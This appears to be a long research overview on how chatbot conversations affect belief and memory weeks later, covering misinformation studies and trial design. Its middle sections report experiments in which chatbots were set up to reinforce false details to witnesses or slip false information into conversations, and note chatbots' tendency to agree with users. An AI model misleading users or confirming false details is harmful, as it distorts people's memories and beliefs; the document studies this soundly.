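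Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how long this lasts. They showed people in the UK 64 obscure trivia statements, half of them false. One false statement was that a galactic year takes 2,500 Earth years. Participants sorted the statements by topic without judging whether they were true. They then rated 16 of these statements, mixed with 16 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). A day, a week and a month later, they rated another 16 of the original statements, again mixed with 16 new ones. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom gave ratings in the final session.

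| Time of test | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

After a month, the effect had shrunk to about a fifth of its original size. Some psychologists had expected it to grow as people forgot where they had read the statements, much as in the sleeper effect.

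Earlier research had not found a consistent decline. A 2010 meta-analysis found no relationship between the delay and the size of the effect, although it mostly compared different studies. Two later experiments directly varied the delay and got conflicting results. One found no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week, while the other found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. Henderson and colleagues provide better evidence because they followed the same people with the same procedure throughout. But they chose statements that people would know nothing about, and participants saw each one only once before rating it. Someone who keeps coming across a claim in chatbot answers, search results and conversations may not show the same decline.

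### Corrected claims still affect reasoning

People often keep relying on a false claim after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) reports that a simple retraction typically only halves the number of times people refer to the false claim.

People sometimes keep relying on a false claim because they don't believe the correction. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky. Participants read about a minibus accident involving elderly passengers, then learned that the passengers were not elderly. More than 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it, and these people used the false detail in their reasoning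 about as often as people who had received no correction.

Researchers can measure belief indirectly with inference questions, which require people to use a claim without asking whether they believe it. To measure belief in the myth that liars give themselves away through physical signs, Swire and colleagues asked what percentage of lies FBI detectives can catch just by looking for such signs. Answers to inference questions about myths correlated at about 0.8 with direct ratings of belief, so the two methods mostly agreed in this case. Inference questions are likely to add more information to direct ratings when people know which answer the researcher wants.

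### How belief in a corrected myth returns

The effect of a correction may not last, even when people accept it. In the main part of their first experiment, Swire and colleagues had 93 students rate their belief in 20 myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10. After each rating, students learned whether the claim was true from either a brief statement or several sentences of explanation. They rated the claims again immediately, half an hour later or a week later, depending on their group. Belief in the myths dropped and stayed low for half an hour, but had partly returned after a week. Belief in the facts rose and stayed up.

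A second experiment with 109 people aged 50 to 87 found the same pattern over the first week. Between one and three weeks, belief in both myths and facts moved back towards its starting level. Detailed explanations worked better than brief ones, particularly after a long delay, but for myths, people aged 65 and over did not get this extra long-term benefit.

Swire and colleagues explain the difference between myths and facts by distinguishing familiarity from recollection. Someone who has forgotten the explanation may still find the claim familiar. That familiarity leads them to the right answer if the claim is a fact, but if it is a myth, they need to recollect that it was false. Something similar may have happened to Ines, who remembered the link between reheating and safety but lost the "not".

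Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested this explanation over a month with 612 Americans. Participants rated 16 false and 16 true claims. Two thirds then read short explanations of why each claim was true or false, and the rest read none. One explanation, for example, said that the type of mercury in vaccines leaves the body quickly. Immediately afterwards, people who had read the explanations still believed 11.7% of the false claims, and a month later they believed 27.4%.

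Participants had also answered a question about whether they remembered the researchers presenting each claim as true or false. Their answers separate people who remember a correction but reject it from people who have forgotten it.

| What people remembered about a false claim they believed | Share of all false claims, immediately | Share after 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers said it was false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
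| The researchers said it was true | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Unsure | 0.6% | 5.6% |

About three quarters of the increase came from people who wrongly remembered that the researchers had called the claim true, and the rest came from people who were unsure. The share who remembered the correction but rejected it did not grow, so people had not become less convinced by corrections they still remembered.

To compare individuals, Swire-Thompson and colleagues calculated how much of the belief removed by the correction had come back:

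b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here p is the rating before the correction, i the rating immediately after it and d the rating a month later. If someone rates a myth at 6, then 1, then 3, b is (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.4, so 40% of the lost belief has returned. People with worse memory for the corrections had higher values of b. The correlation was 0.58, so memory accounted for about a third of the variation in b between people (0.58² ≈ 0.34). The paper's higher figure of 66% is an estimate of what this share would be if memory and b were both measured without error.

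This correlation does not prove that forgetting caused the belief to return. People may instead decide that a claim sounds true and then conclude that the researchers must have said so. Experiments with reminders give better evidence that memory matters. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes one in which false information affected people's reasoning less when the correction fully reminded them of what they had read earlier. In everyday life, people may forget corrections faster than in these experiments, since Swire-Thompson and colleagues made participants pay attention to each one by having them rate how surprising it was. The claims were also fairly unemotional, so the results may not apply to beliefs that are part of someone's politics or identity.

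Belief in a false claim can remain below its original level after a correction. In *Debriefing works*, participants gave the invented stories an average truth rating of 28.9 in the original study and 20.6 at the follow-up, after learning that the stories were false. But the researchers have no rating from immediately after the correction, so belief could have fallen further and then partly recovered.

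### Do corrections backfire?

A correction usually repeats the false claim, which makes the claim more familiar. This raised the worry that people might believe a myth more after reading a correction than if they had never read it, which psychologists call a familiarity backfire effect. Much of the worry came from an unpublished 2007 manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, in which people read a flyer listing myths and facts about flu vaccines. Half an hour later, they mistook 15% of the myths for facts but only 2% of the facts for myths. This shows that people forget corrections, but it does not show that the flyer increased belief in the myths, because there were no comparable results from people who had not read it.

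Most later experiments have not found the effect. In Swire and colleagues' experiments, average belief in the myths stayed below its starting level at every delay. In the month-long experiment, about 10% of people believed the myths more at the end than at the start, but random variation in ratings between sessions would produce some increases like these.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test, which compares people who read a correction with people who never saw the claim. People with no exposure rated their belief in the false claims at 4.29 on average. People who read only a fact-check rated it at 2.37 immediately and 3.99 after a delay, so the fact-check had lost most of its benefit by then but had done no harm. People who read only the false claim rated it at 3.88 immediately and 5.06 after the delay. Henderson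 and colleagues found a steady decline instead, so the effect of repetition may depend on the kind of claim. People who read both the claim and the fact-check gave a delayed rating of 3.82, well below those who read only the claim.

*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reports a similar result over a longer period. Belief in myths rose between one and three weeks after the corrections, but every format of correction still worked better than none. A post on Shaping Tomorrow's World cautions that not finding a backfire effect in these studies does not prove that it never happens, since familiarity could still outweigh a correction in some circumstances. Still, the evidence gives chatbot developers little reason to avoid naming a myth when they correct it, and the greater risk is that users forget the correction.

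### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, applied the misinformation procedure to chatbots. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. After the participants had played Pac-Man for a few minutes, they were randomly assigned to four groups of 50. The comparison group received no misleading questions. The other three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

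One group answered these questions in an online survey. Another answered them in a chat with a supposed AI police officer that followed a fixed script. In the last group, the AI police officer used GPT-4 to comment on the answers, and the researchers had instructed it to reinforce the false details. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. When another doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that their answer did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

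After another short break, the participants took a memory test that included five questions about the false details. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the same test again.

| Group | False memories out of 5, immediately | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|
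| Comparison group | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the first day, the scripted chatbot did not cause significantly more false memories than the survey, while the GPT-4 chatbot caused more than either. So the feedback seems to have mattered more than the chat format. The paper's figure of 36.4% is the average share of false details that people accepted (1.82 out of five), though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users who were misled.

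Over the week, the gap between the GPT-4 group and the comparison group shrank from 1.28 false memories to 0.82, or from about 1.2 SD to 0.7 SD. The GPT-4 group's score barely changed, but the comparison group's nearly doubled, so measuring only the GPT-4 group would have missed the decline in the effect. The gap was still statistically significant, but the GPT-4 group no longer differed significantly from the survey group or the scripted chatbot group.

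The memory test itself may explain why the comparison group developed false memories. Its questions about whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car and whether one robber had a tattoo introduced the false details on the first day. A week later, those details may have seemed familiar while memory of the video had faded. Participants may also have guessed more as they forgot the video. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone took the test twice. If the test did mislead the comparison group, the gap of 0.82 understates how much the GPT-4 group differed from people who had never come across the false details.

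Confidence followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 3, the GPT-4 group's confidence in its false memories was 1.02 at first and 1.12 after a week. The comparison group's rose from 0.48 to 0.68, so the gap narrowed slightly but remained large.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and developers have released several generations of models since. A newer model might refuse to confirm false evidence to a witness, or it might confirm it more convincingly. Chan and colleagues wrote the misleading questions and told the model to support them. They showed that a chatbot set up to mislead can distort people's memories, but not how often ordinary chatbots do. A chatbot without such instructions could have the same effect if it agrees with a false detail that a user brings up, since chatbots tend to agree with users.

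### False details in other conversations

Members of the same team later tested a less obvious form of deception in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). In an experiment with 180 people, chatbots that slipped false information into conversations increased false memories. The setting is closer to everyday use than a police interview, because people often ask chatbots about something they have read. However, the researchers tested only immediate recall, as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out. Participants also had only one article as their source, whereas people outside an experiment can check details that matter to them in other sources.

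AI-altered images can also create false memories. The MIT Media Lab reports an experiment in which people looked at photographs and later saw either the originals again or AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered photographs had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. The one-week test by Chan and colleagues is the only one of these chatbot experiments that shows whether the false memories lasted, and a week is too short to show what would remain after a month.

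### What a test would find at each delay

The table sets out what a researcher should expect from each process. "Likely" marks predictions for delays that the experiments above did not cover.

| Process | 1 day | 1 week | 1 month | Question that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation effect | Strong, especially if the misleading detail came just before the test | Weaker if the detail came straight after the event, unless someone reinforced it; stronger if it came just before the test | Likely mostly guessing, unless people met the detail again recently | "Which of these did you see?", with the true and the misleading detail among the options |
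| Repetition | Repeated claims rated 0.39 points truer on a 7-point scale | 0.27 points truer | 0.14 points truer | "How true is this claim?", for claims from the conversation and similar new ones |
| Continued influence of a corrected claim | Likely present even in people who remember the correction | Stronger than on the first day, as people forget the correction | Likely stronger still | "Your neighbour left cooked rice out overnight. What should she do with it?" |
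| Return of a corrected belief | Likely small | Partial return, but belief still below its starting level | Belief in 27% of corrected myths, up from 12% immediately after correction | "Is this claim true?", followed by "Did the chatbot say it was true or false?" |

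## Choosing the comparison, the delay and the number of participants

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher who wants to know what people believe weeks after asking a chatbot about food safety has to choose a comparison group, a delay, an access rule and a set of claims to ask about. Each choice changes what the study measures, and together they determine how many participants it needs.

### The comparison group

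Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, advise researchers to pick the comparison group that best serves the trial's main purpose. They were writing for a US National Institutes of Health panel about programmes that change health behaviour, but the advice also applies to studies of AI conversations. Comparison with a group that receives nothing shows whether a programme works at all, while comparison with a group that receives an existing alternative shows whether it works any better. A group that gets the same amount of attention, without the supposed active ingredient, helps to show why the programme works.

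For a study of chatbot users, the main options are these:

| Comparison group | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No activity | Does the conversation change later belief at all? | The effect may come from spending time on the subject, not from the chatbot |
| Unrelated chat | Does the content matter, beyond the time and attention people give a chatbot? | Almost any relevant information would beat it |
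| Web search | Do people end up better informed than if they had looked it up? | What people find varies, and may include AI-written answers |
| Textbook passage | Does a conversation work better than reading the same facts? | Few people would read a textbook instead |
| Practice without AI | Do people end up better at judging claims than if they had worked through some on their own? | It takes effort, so more people may drop out |

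Suppose 60% of chatbot users know a month after the conversation that reheating does not make old rice safe. The figure is 40% among people who did nothing, 58% among those who searched the web and 62% among those who read a textbook passage. The chatbot's developer could truthfully report a gain of 20 percentage points over doing nothing, and a critic could correctly point out that the textbook passage did slightly better.

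Freedland and colleagues observe that arguments about comparison groups are often about what a trial is for. If a reviewer insists on a different group, the study may no longer answer the researcher's original question. They also say that a tougher comparison is not always more rigorous. An unrelated chat is a good first comparison when nobody yet knows whether a conversation has any effect after a month, but it does little to help people choose between a chatbot and a search engine.

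Web search is the most realistic comparison for many questions, but also the hardest to define. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that studies of AI use vary widely in the help they allow the comparison group, from basic internet search to human experts. One pointed out that people always have some technology already, as programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so unless the researcher blocks these, a study comparing chatbots with search may partly compare one AI system with another.

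Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems in *Althea*, which tested an AI fact-checking system with 961 people in the US. One group explored evidence with the system's help, another read its verdict and sources, and a third read unrelated news. A fourth group checked claims on their own, using whatever websites and tools they normally would. Ten days later, the fourth group judged 77% of new claims correctly, compared with 59% to 61% in the other groups.

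The self-search group's lead is weaker evidence for checking things yourself than it looks, because Churina and colleagues recruited that group after the other three and so did not assign people to it at random. Only 46% of its members came back for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been the better fact-checkers. The lead remained after a worst-case adjustment for this dropout. However, nobody recorded what the group consulted, so some members may have asked a chatbot. Recruiting all four groups together would have allowed random assignment, and logging what people opened would have shown whether they used a chatbot.

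### When to test, and how often

The delay before testing should match when people will use the belief. Someone who asks about leftover rice may need the answer within days, but someone who asks about a pension may not act on the answer for months. Trattner suggests testing after 7 to 14 days, and again later for tools that people use repeatedly, and warns that a one-week test cannot establish effects over months.

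A single follow-up also cannot show whether an effect fades at a steady rate or more slowly over time. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, studied "inoculation", or warning people about misleading arguments before they meet them. In one experiment, Americans read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change and then a misleading petition that disputed it. The message raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.74 SD when the petition followed immediately, 0.38 SD when it followed after eight days and 0.28 SD after 29 days. The effect was still present at 29 days, although a straight line through the first two results would reach zero by about day 17.

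Testing the same people several times is inexpensive and shows which individuals changed their minds. But an early test can strengthen memory, as it did for Roediger and Karpicke's students, and so alter later results.

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this problem can be. People watched a short video that taught them to recognise untrustworthy social media posts, and only some of them rated a set of posts straight afterwards. After 48 hours, those who had taken this early test outperformed the comparison group by 0.42 SD, and the others by 0.01 SD, which is not a detectable effect. A second study, with a game instead of a video, gave similar results. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment with the same pattern over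 a longer period. The benefits of a 15-minute game had worn off after two months, but lasted for three months when people took repeated tests.

In these studies, the early test gave people practice at the skill they had just learned. A few questions about rice might strengthen memory less. But most chatbot users never take a quiz after a conversation, so a study that quizzes everyone may overstate how much ordinary users retain.

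The solution is to have a separate group that answers questions only at follow-up. A computer randomly assigns each participant both to an activity and to a test date:

| | Tested immediately | Tested only after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversation | Group A | Group B |
| Comparison activity | Group C | Group D |

The immediate effect is A's average score minus C's, and the effect after a month is B's minus D's. Nobody in B or D has seen the questions before the one-month test. If the researcher also tests A and C again after a month, comparing the difference between A and C at that point with the difference between B and D shows how much the early test changed the measured effect. This design needs more participants, and it measures changes in group averages but not in individuals.

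Maertens and colleagues used separate samples of this kind for the climate message. For a game they also tested, they saved money by giving the comparison group all three tests, because earlier research had found that repeated testing hardly affected people who had not played. That shortcut is risky in a study of chatbots, because in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment the comparison group's false memories nearly doubled in the week after its first test.

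Some participants also return late. Maertens and colleagues kept only those who came back within three days of the planned date, so their "ten-day" result did not include people who returned after three weeks.

### The access rule

A closed-book test measures what people believe from memory alone. If the researcher allows ordinary web search, the test also measures whether people notice that they need to check and whether they find the right answer. If the researcher allows the chatbot, the test measures how well people do with its help. That matters for people who always ask it first, but it no longer measures retained belief. The rule has to be the same for every group.

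Participants at home can break the rule in seconds. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is likely to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the comparison group cannot easily get the drug. Others suggested monitoring people's AI use, blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and designing payments that reward compliance. The easiest check is an "amnesty" question after the test, which lets people admit without penalty that they looked something up. The researcher should ask separately whether participants used AI to learn about the subject during the delay. Doing so doesn't break the test's rules, but it helps to explain a small difference between the groups.

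Deleting everyone who admits to looking something up can bias the result. People who know least have the most reason to cheat, and the comparison group probably contains more of them, so deleting those who cheated would make that group look better informed than it was. Keeping them is also a problem, because their answers show what they found rather than what they believed. Trattner advises keeping the analysis of everyone in their assigned groups separate from any analysis that excludes rule-breakers, and planning both in advance.

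### Discussed, related and new claims

The researcher can ask Ines about the claim she discussed, that reheating makes old rice safe. The researcher can also ask whether reheating makes pasta safe after a night on the counter, which she never asked about but which involves the same reasoning. Asking about an unrelated claim, such as that a supplement improves sleep, would test whether the conversation made her better at judging claims in general.

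Churina and colleagues included both old and new claims in their follow-up. The table shows the share of these claims that people judged correctly in each of the three groups that the researchers randomised together.

| Group | Claims from the first session, immediately | Same claims after 10 days | New claims after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| AI verdict with sources | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
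| Exploring evidence with AI | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |

On the old claims, the AI groups' lead shrank from about 26 points to eight or nine after ten days. On new claims, they had no lead. Researchers had to test both kinds of claim to find that the AI's effect on the old claims partly lasted but that it taught people no general skill.

Churina and colleagues warn that repeating claims makes them seem truer, because they become familiar. This may be why the news group did worse on the old claims the second time. But every group had seen the claims equally often, so comparing the groups should cancel out most of this distortion.

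Related claims need to be written carefully so that people can't answer them from memory. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. People solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an AI coach and then tackled similar puzzles alone. The later puzzles required the same strategic ideas but had a different best opening move, so remembering the coach's answer didn't help. Because the solo puzzles came in the same session, the experiment tested whether people could apply what they had learned, but not whether they retained it.

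If the later test uses new claims, researchers also need to decide exactly what people were supposed to learn. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a sports drink that improved the performance of trained athletes. A person might remember the answer, that the drink works, or learn a rule, which is to ask whether results from athletes apply to people who rarely exercise. They can use the rule on a new claim, such as one about a reading app that researchers have tested only on children. The later test should include claims that people ought to accept as well as ones they ought to doubt, because otherwise someone who has simply become suspicious of everything will get a high score.

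### Trattner's protocol

Trattner's protocol for AI fact-checking tools combines most of these decisions. He has not yet run it in full. It has five stages:

1. Everyone judges some claims without AI, to establish a baseline.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to one of four activities. Two involve AI: one version gives its verdict first, and the other shows the evidence and asks for the user's own judgment before giving the same verdict. The third group practises on comparable claims without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time.
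3. The AI users judge more claims straight away, with the tool randomly available for some and not for others.
4. After a delay, for example 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI.
5. The researchers tell participants the correct answers.

Because the third stage is another chance to learn, Trattner suggests that a random subset of each group could skip it, much as groups B and D skip the early test above.

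The protocol yields two quantities. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference that earlier practice makes to later performance without the tool:

ETE(c, k) = E[Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

Here c is an activity, such as practice with AI, and k is the comparison activity. Y_later(c) is 1 if a person would judge a claim correctly at the delayed test after activity c, and 0 if not. E is the average over people and claims. No one can do both activities for the first time, so the researcher randomly assigns people to one or the other and estimates the ETE as the difference in accuracy between the groups. The delay, the access rule, the kind of new claim and any tests in between must be the same for both groups, and changing any of them gives a different ETE.

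The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is the difference that the tool makes while people have it:

TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, with tool) − Y_now(c, without tool)]

Y_now is the same kind of score for the claims people judge straight after practising. Despite the name, a large TRC does not mean that people have lost a skill or become dependent. A calculator would have a large TRC for long division, even among people who are as good at it as they ever were.

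In Trattner's invented example, people judge 70% of claims correctly at the delayed test after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after an unrelated activity. The AI adds 20 points while it is available.

- ETE compared with practice without AI: 70 − 70 = 0 points
- ETE compared with the unrelated activity: 70 − 60 = 10 points
- TRC: 20 points, for instance 90% correct with the tool and 70% without it

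People who had practised with the AI were better at judging claims than people who had done an unrelated activity, and about as good as people who had practised alone. Trattner calls the combination of a large TRC and an ETE of zero "verification on loan", because the tool's extra help disappears when the tool does. The label applies only to the comparison with practising alone, and only if the study is precise enough to show that the two groups are about equal. Without the unrelated-activity group, a researcher would not know that both kinds of practice had worked.

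A study by Trattner and colleagues shows how easily a design can fail to measure these quantities. It randomly assigned 552 US adults to practise judging health claims with one of the two AI versions or with sources alone. Immediately afterwards, the AI users judged four claims with the tool and then four without it. Without the tool, accuracy fell by 19 points in the group that had seen the verdict first and by 28 points in the group that had seen the evidence first. Because the claims without the tool always came last, tiredness or practice could have contributed to these differences, so they may not be accurate TRCs. The study also had no group that did an unrelated activity, so it could not show whether anyone had learned anything.

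The protocol covers only new claims, whereas retained belief also covers the claims people discussed. A researcher can calculate the same kind of difference for discussed claims, but should report it separately. In Churina and colleagues' data, the AI groups kept a lead on discussed claims but had none on new ones, and an average of the two would have hidden this contrast.

### The number of participants

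To detect an effect of a given size with two equal groups, a study needs approximately this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would give a false positive 5% of the time if there were no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

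Suppose a persuasive AI conversation shifts belief by 0.36 SD when measured immediately afterwards, which is a plausible amount. Detecting this takes 15.7 / 0.36², or about 121 people per group. If 40% of the effect lasts until the follow-up, the researcher has to detect 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 SD, which takes about 757 people per group. This is 6.25 times as many because the formula divides by the square of the effect. If only 80% of participants return, the researcher must recruit 757 / 0.8, or about 946 per group. Some effects are much smaller, and detecting one of 0.034 SD would take about 13,600 people per group.

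| Effect at the time of the test | People tested per group | Recruits per group if 80% return | People tested per group with a good baseline measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 | 151 | 62 |
| 0.144 SD | 757 | 946 | 386 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 17,000 | 6,900 |

These numbers assume that each person contributes one independent score, that scores vary equally in both groups and at both dates, and that there is one main comparison. They also assume that the people who drop out are much like those who return. The number of participants needed also depends on the comparison group. If a textbook passage produces half the lasting effect of a conversation, the difference between them is 0.072 SD, and detecting it takes four times as many people as comparing the conversation with an unrelated chat.

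A return rate of 80% may be optimistic. In Trattner and colleagues' study, 86% came back after about eight days. In their climate experiment, Maertens and colleagues lost 24% of participants at ten days and 48% at 30 days. They had planned for a 30% loss, and ended up with an average of 260 people per group instead of 328. With a loss of 48%, the 757 people in the example would require about 1,456 recruits per group. Even if the estimated return rate is correct, fewer people than expected may come back, so Trattner recommends recruiting extra people if the study needs a minimum number.

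Asking about beliefs before the conversation can reduce the number of participants a study needs. Much of the variation at follow-up existed before the conversation, and the researcher can adjust for it statistically, as Maertens and colleagues did. If baseline and follow-up scores have a correlation of r, this adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51, so the study needs about half as many people, as in the last column of the table. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs only 9% fewer. Subtracting each person's baseline score from their follow-up score is less efficient. It multiplies the required number by 2 × (1 − r), which increases the number when the correlation is below 0.5.

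A baseline question shows people the claim before the conversation and may prompt them to ask the chatbot about it. A researcher can reduce these effects by asking the question several days earlier and mixing the important claims with others.

Using separate groups for each test date adds relatively few participants, because the immediate effect is larger and takes fewer people to detect. In the example without a baseline measure, the researcher could recruit 121 people per activity for the immediate test and 946 for the follow-up. The total would be 2,134, which is 242 more than in a study with no immediate test. Those 242 people would be enough to detect the immediate effect, but not to measure it precisely. Showing that two groups are nearly equal can also take many participants. In Trattner's simulations of a test of new claims, it took about 530 people per group to show that two groups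 differed by less than two percentage points, and about 2,100 to show that they differed by less than one.

More participants cannot make up for too few claims. If researchers ask everyone only about rice, a larger sample makes the result for rice more precise but doesn't show how the chatbot affects beliefs about vaccines or pensions. To draw conclusions about a chatbot in general, researchers have to sample claims as well as people, and allow for variation between claims when calculating the size of the study.

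## Writing questions that capture belief

Suppose a chatbot has wrongly told four people that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter. A month later, a researcher shows them that statement and all four tick "true". Leila believes it and would eat the rice. Tom has no idea and picks an answer at random. Priya remembers the sentence from the chat but doubts it. Mark thinks it is false but assumes the researcher wants the chatbot's answer. Only Leila holds a false belief, but a count of wrong answers would include all four.

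Better questions can separate them. Tom will probably admit that he is guessing if the question lets him. Priya needs an instruction to say what she thinks is true now, whatever she has read. Mark's error is the hardest to detect, and random assignment does not cancel it out, because people in the comparison group never used the chatbot and have nothing to repeat. Researchers can help by telling participants that they have no preferred answer, and by asking about the belief indirectly, such as what participants would do with the rice.

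### When a wrong answer is only a guess

People often answer survey questions about things they have never thought about. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) tested whether people who give wrong answers firmly believe them. He asked people factual questions and how certain they were of their answers, then repeated the questions between a week and a year later. Someone who firmly believes an answer should give it both times, with about the same certainty.

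One question was which of four areas the US government spends least on: foreign aid (the right answer), defence, health insurance for older people or state pensions. One to three weeks later, 65.1% of people who had been right gave the same answer, compared with 48.6% of those who had been wrong. People choosing at random would repeat their answer 25% of the time. Those who had felt certain of a wrong answer were hardly more consistent than those who had been unsure.

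In later surveys, people gave their certainty as a percentage, with 50% meaning a pure guess between two answers. When Graham asked again, people who had been 100% certain of a right answer gave it about a 95% chance of being right, while those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it about 75%. On the false claim that antibiotics kill viruses, people who answered wrong were about 80% sure at first, but later gave their original answer only about a 60% chance. People who answered right went from about 90% to 84%.

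Graham thinks most of these wrong answers were guesses, either blind or "miseducated". A blind guesser has no relevant information, while a miseducated guesser works out an answer on the spot from misleading cues. One Republican was 87% sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that the argument about his birthplace would have ended if he had. A year later, the same person was 75% sure that Obama had released it.

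Right answers can be guesses too. People who correctly said that the Trump administration had not secured cuts to the budget of the CDC, the US public health agency, were 75% sure at first but later gave that answer only a 54% chance. People who were 100% certain of the wrong answer still gave it an 86% chance later, the firmest false belief in any of the surveys. Researchers therefore need to check how stable the answers to each question are. Across the surveys, people later showed even a modest belief in their answer only if they had first said they were at least 90% certain of it.

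Other studies have found more conviction. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) used several methods, including bets on future events, to test whether Americans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election meant it. Nearly all did, although only about half of them were confident. *Convictions or Plausibility Judgements?* (Nera and Sutton, 2025) asked 582 Americans about ten conspiracy theories. Of those who completely agreed or completely disagreed with a theory, 76.9% thought the evidence definitely proved them right. But this figure includes people who correctly rejected a theory, and Graham would expect their answers to be firm too. Nera and Sutton also did not ask participants again later.

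In a delayed belief test, an answer can also change because the person has forgotten what the chatbot told them, so a change between the day of the chat and a month later does not show that the first answer was a guess. Researchers could ask a random subset of participants the same questions again a few days after the one-month test, when they should have forgotten little more. If the people who said "true" at one month split evenly between "true" and "false" a few days later, most of them were guessing. Some people will repeat an answer because they remember giving it, so this check will make beliefs look a little firmer than they are.

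### What each question format misses

| Format | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | "Antibiotics kill viruses. True or false?" | How sure people are, and whether they guessed |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | "How true is this, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true)?" | Whether 70 means "probably true" or "mostly true" |
| Stated probability | "What is the chance that this is true?" | Whether 50% means an even chance or no idea |
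| Open recall | "What do antibiotics work against?" | Beliefs that people do not think to mention, and whether they accept what they repeat |
| Multiple choice | "Do antibiotics kill bacteria, viruses, both or neither?" | Whether people would have thought of the answer without seeing it |
| Decision | "You have a cold and some leftover antibiotics. Would you take them?" | Whether people decided for another reason, such as a dislike of pills |

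True-or-false questions also make effects look smaller, because guessers are often right. Suppose 40% of chatbot users and 20% of the comparison group know an answer after a month, and everyone else guesses blindly. The users will score 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%. The comparison group will score 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. A 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 10-point difference in scores. With four options, the scores would be 55% and 40%, a difference of 15 points.

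Multiple choice reduces lucky guesses, but the wrong options can mislead people. Graham describes an earlier study in which about one in ten people were "very" or "absolutely" certain of a wrong answer about politicians or political procedures. He blames options such as Nancy Pelosi, who was a leader in the House of Representatives, in a question about the Senate minority leader. Hardly anyone would have believed she held that position before reading the question.

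Ratings of agreement are ambiguous in another way, because someone who "completely agrees" with a claim may mean that they know it is true or only that it sounds right. In a further study with 495 people, Nera and Sutton found that agreement correlated more strongly with ratings of truth (0.92) than with ratings of plausibility (0.82). Both correlations are so high that the distinction may make little practical difference for conspiracy theories. A chatbot user who half remembers an answer may be less clear about the distinction, so asking whether the claim is true is safer.

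Bets are decisions that depend on little besides the belief. Graham let people choose between two tickets for a prize draw. One won if their answer was right, and the other won with a fixed chance, such as 8 in 10. Someone who chooses their answer over an 8 in 10 chance, but a 9 in 10 chance over their answer, must think their answer is 80% to 90% likely to be right. Both tickets offer the same prize, so the choice does not depend on whether the person likes taking risks. Graham also used the bets to measure a belief twice in one session, before people had time to learn anything new. People again backed away from wrong answers more than from right ones. However, a prize gives people a reason to look up the answer.

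### Building a set of claims

If every claim in a test is true, someone who believes everything will get full marks. People who are unsure also tend to answer "true" more often than "false". A test should therefore contain equal numbers of true and false claims. Trattner suggests measuring discernment, which is the average rating people give to true claims minus the average they give to false ones. Suppose a chat raises the average rating of true claims from 60 to 70 and of false claims from 40 to 50. People now believe both kinds of claim more, but their discernment is still 20.

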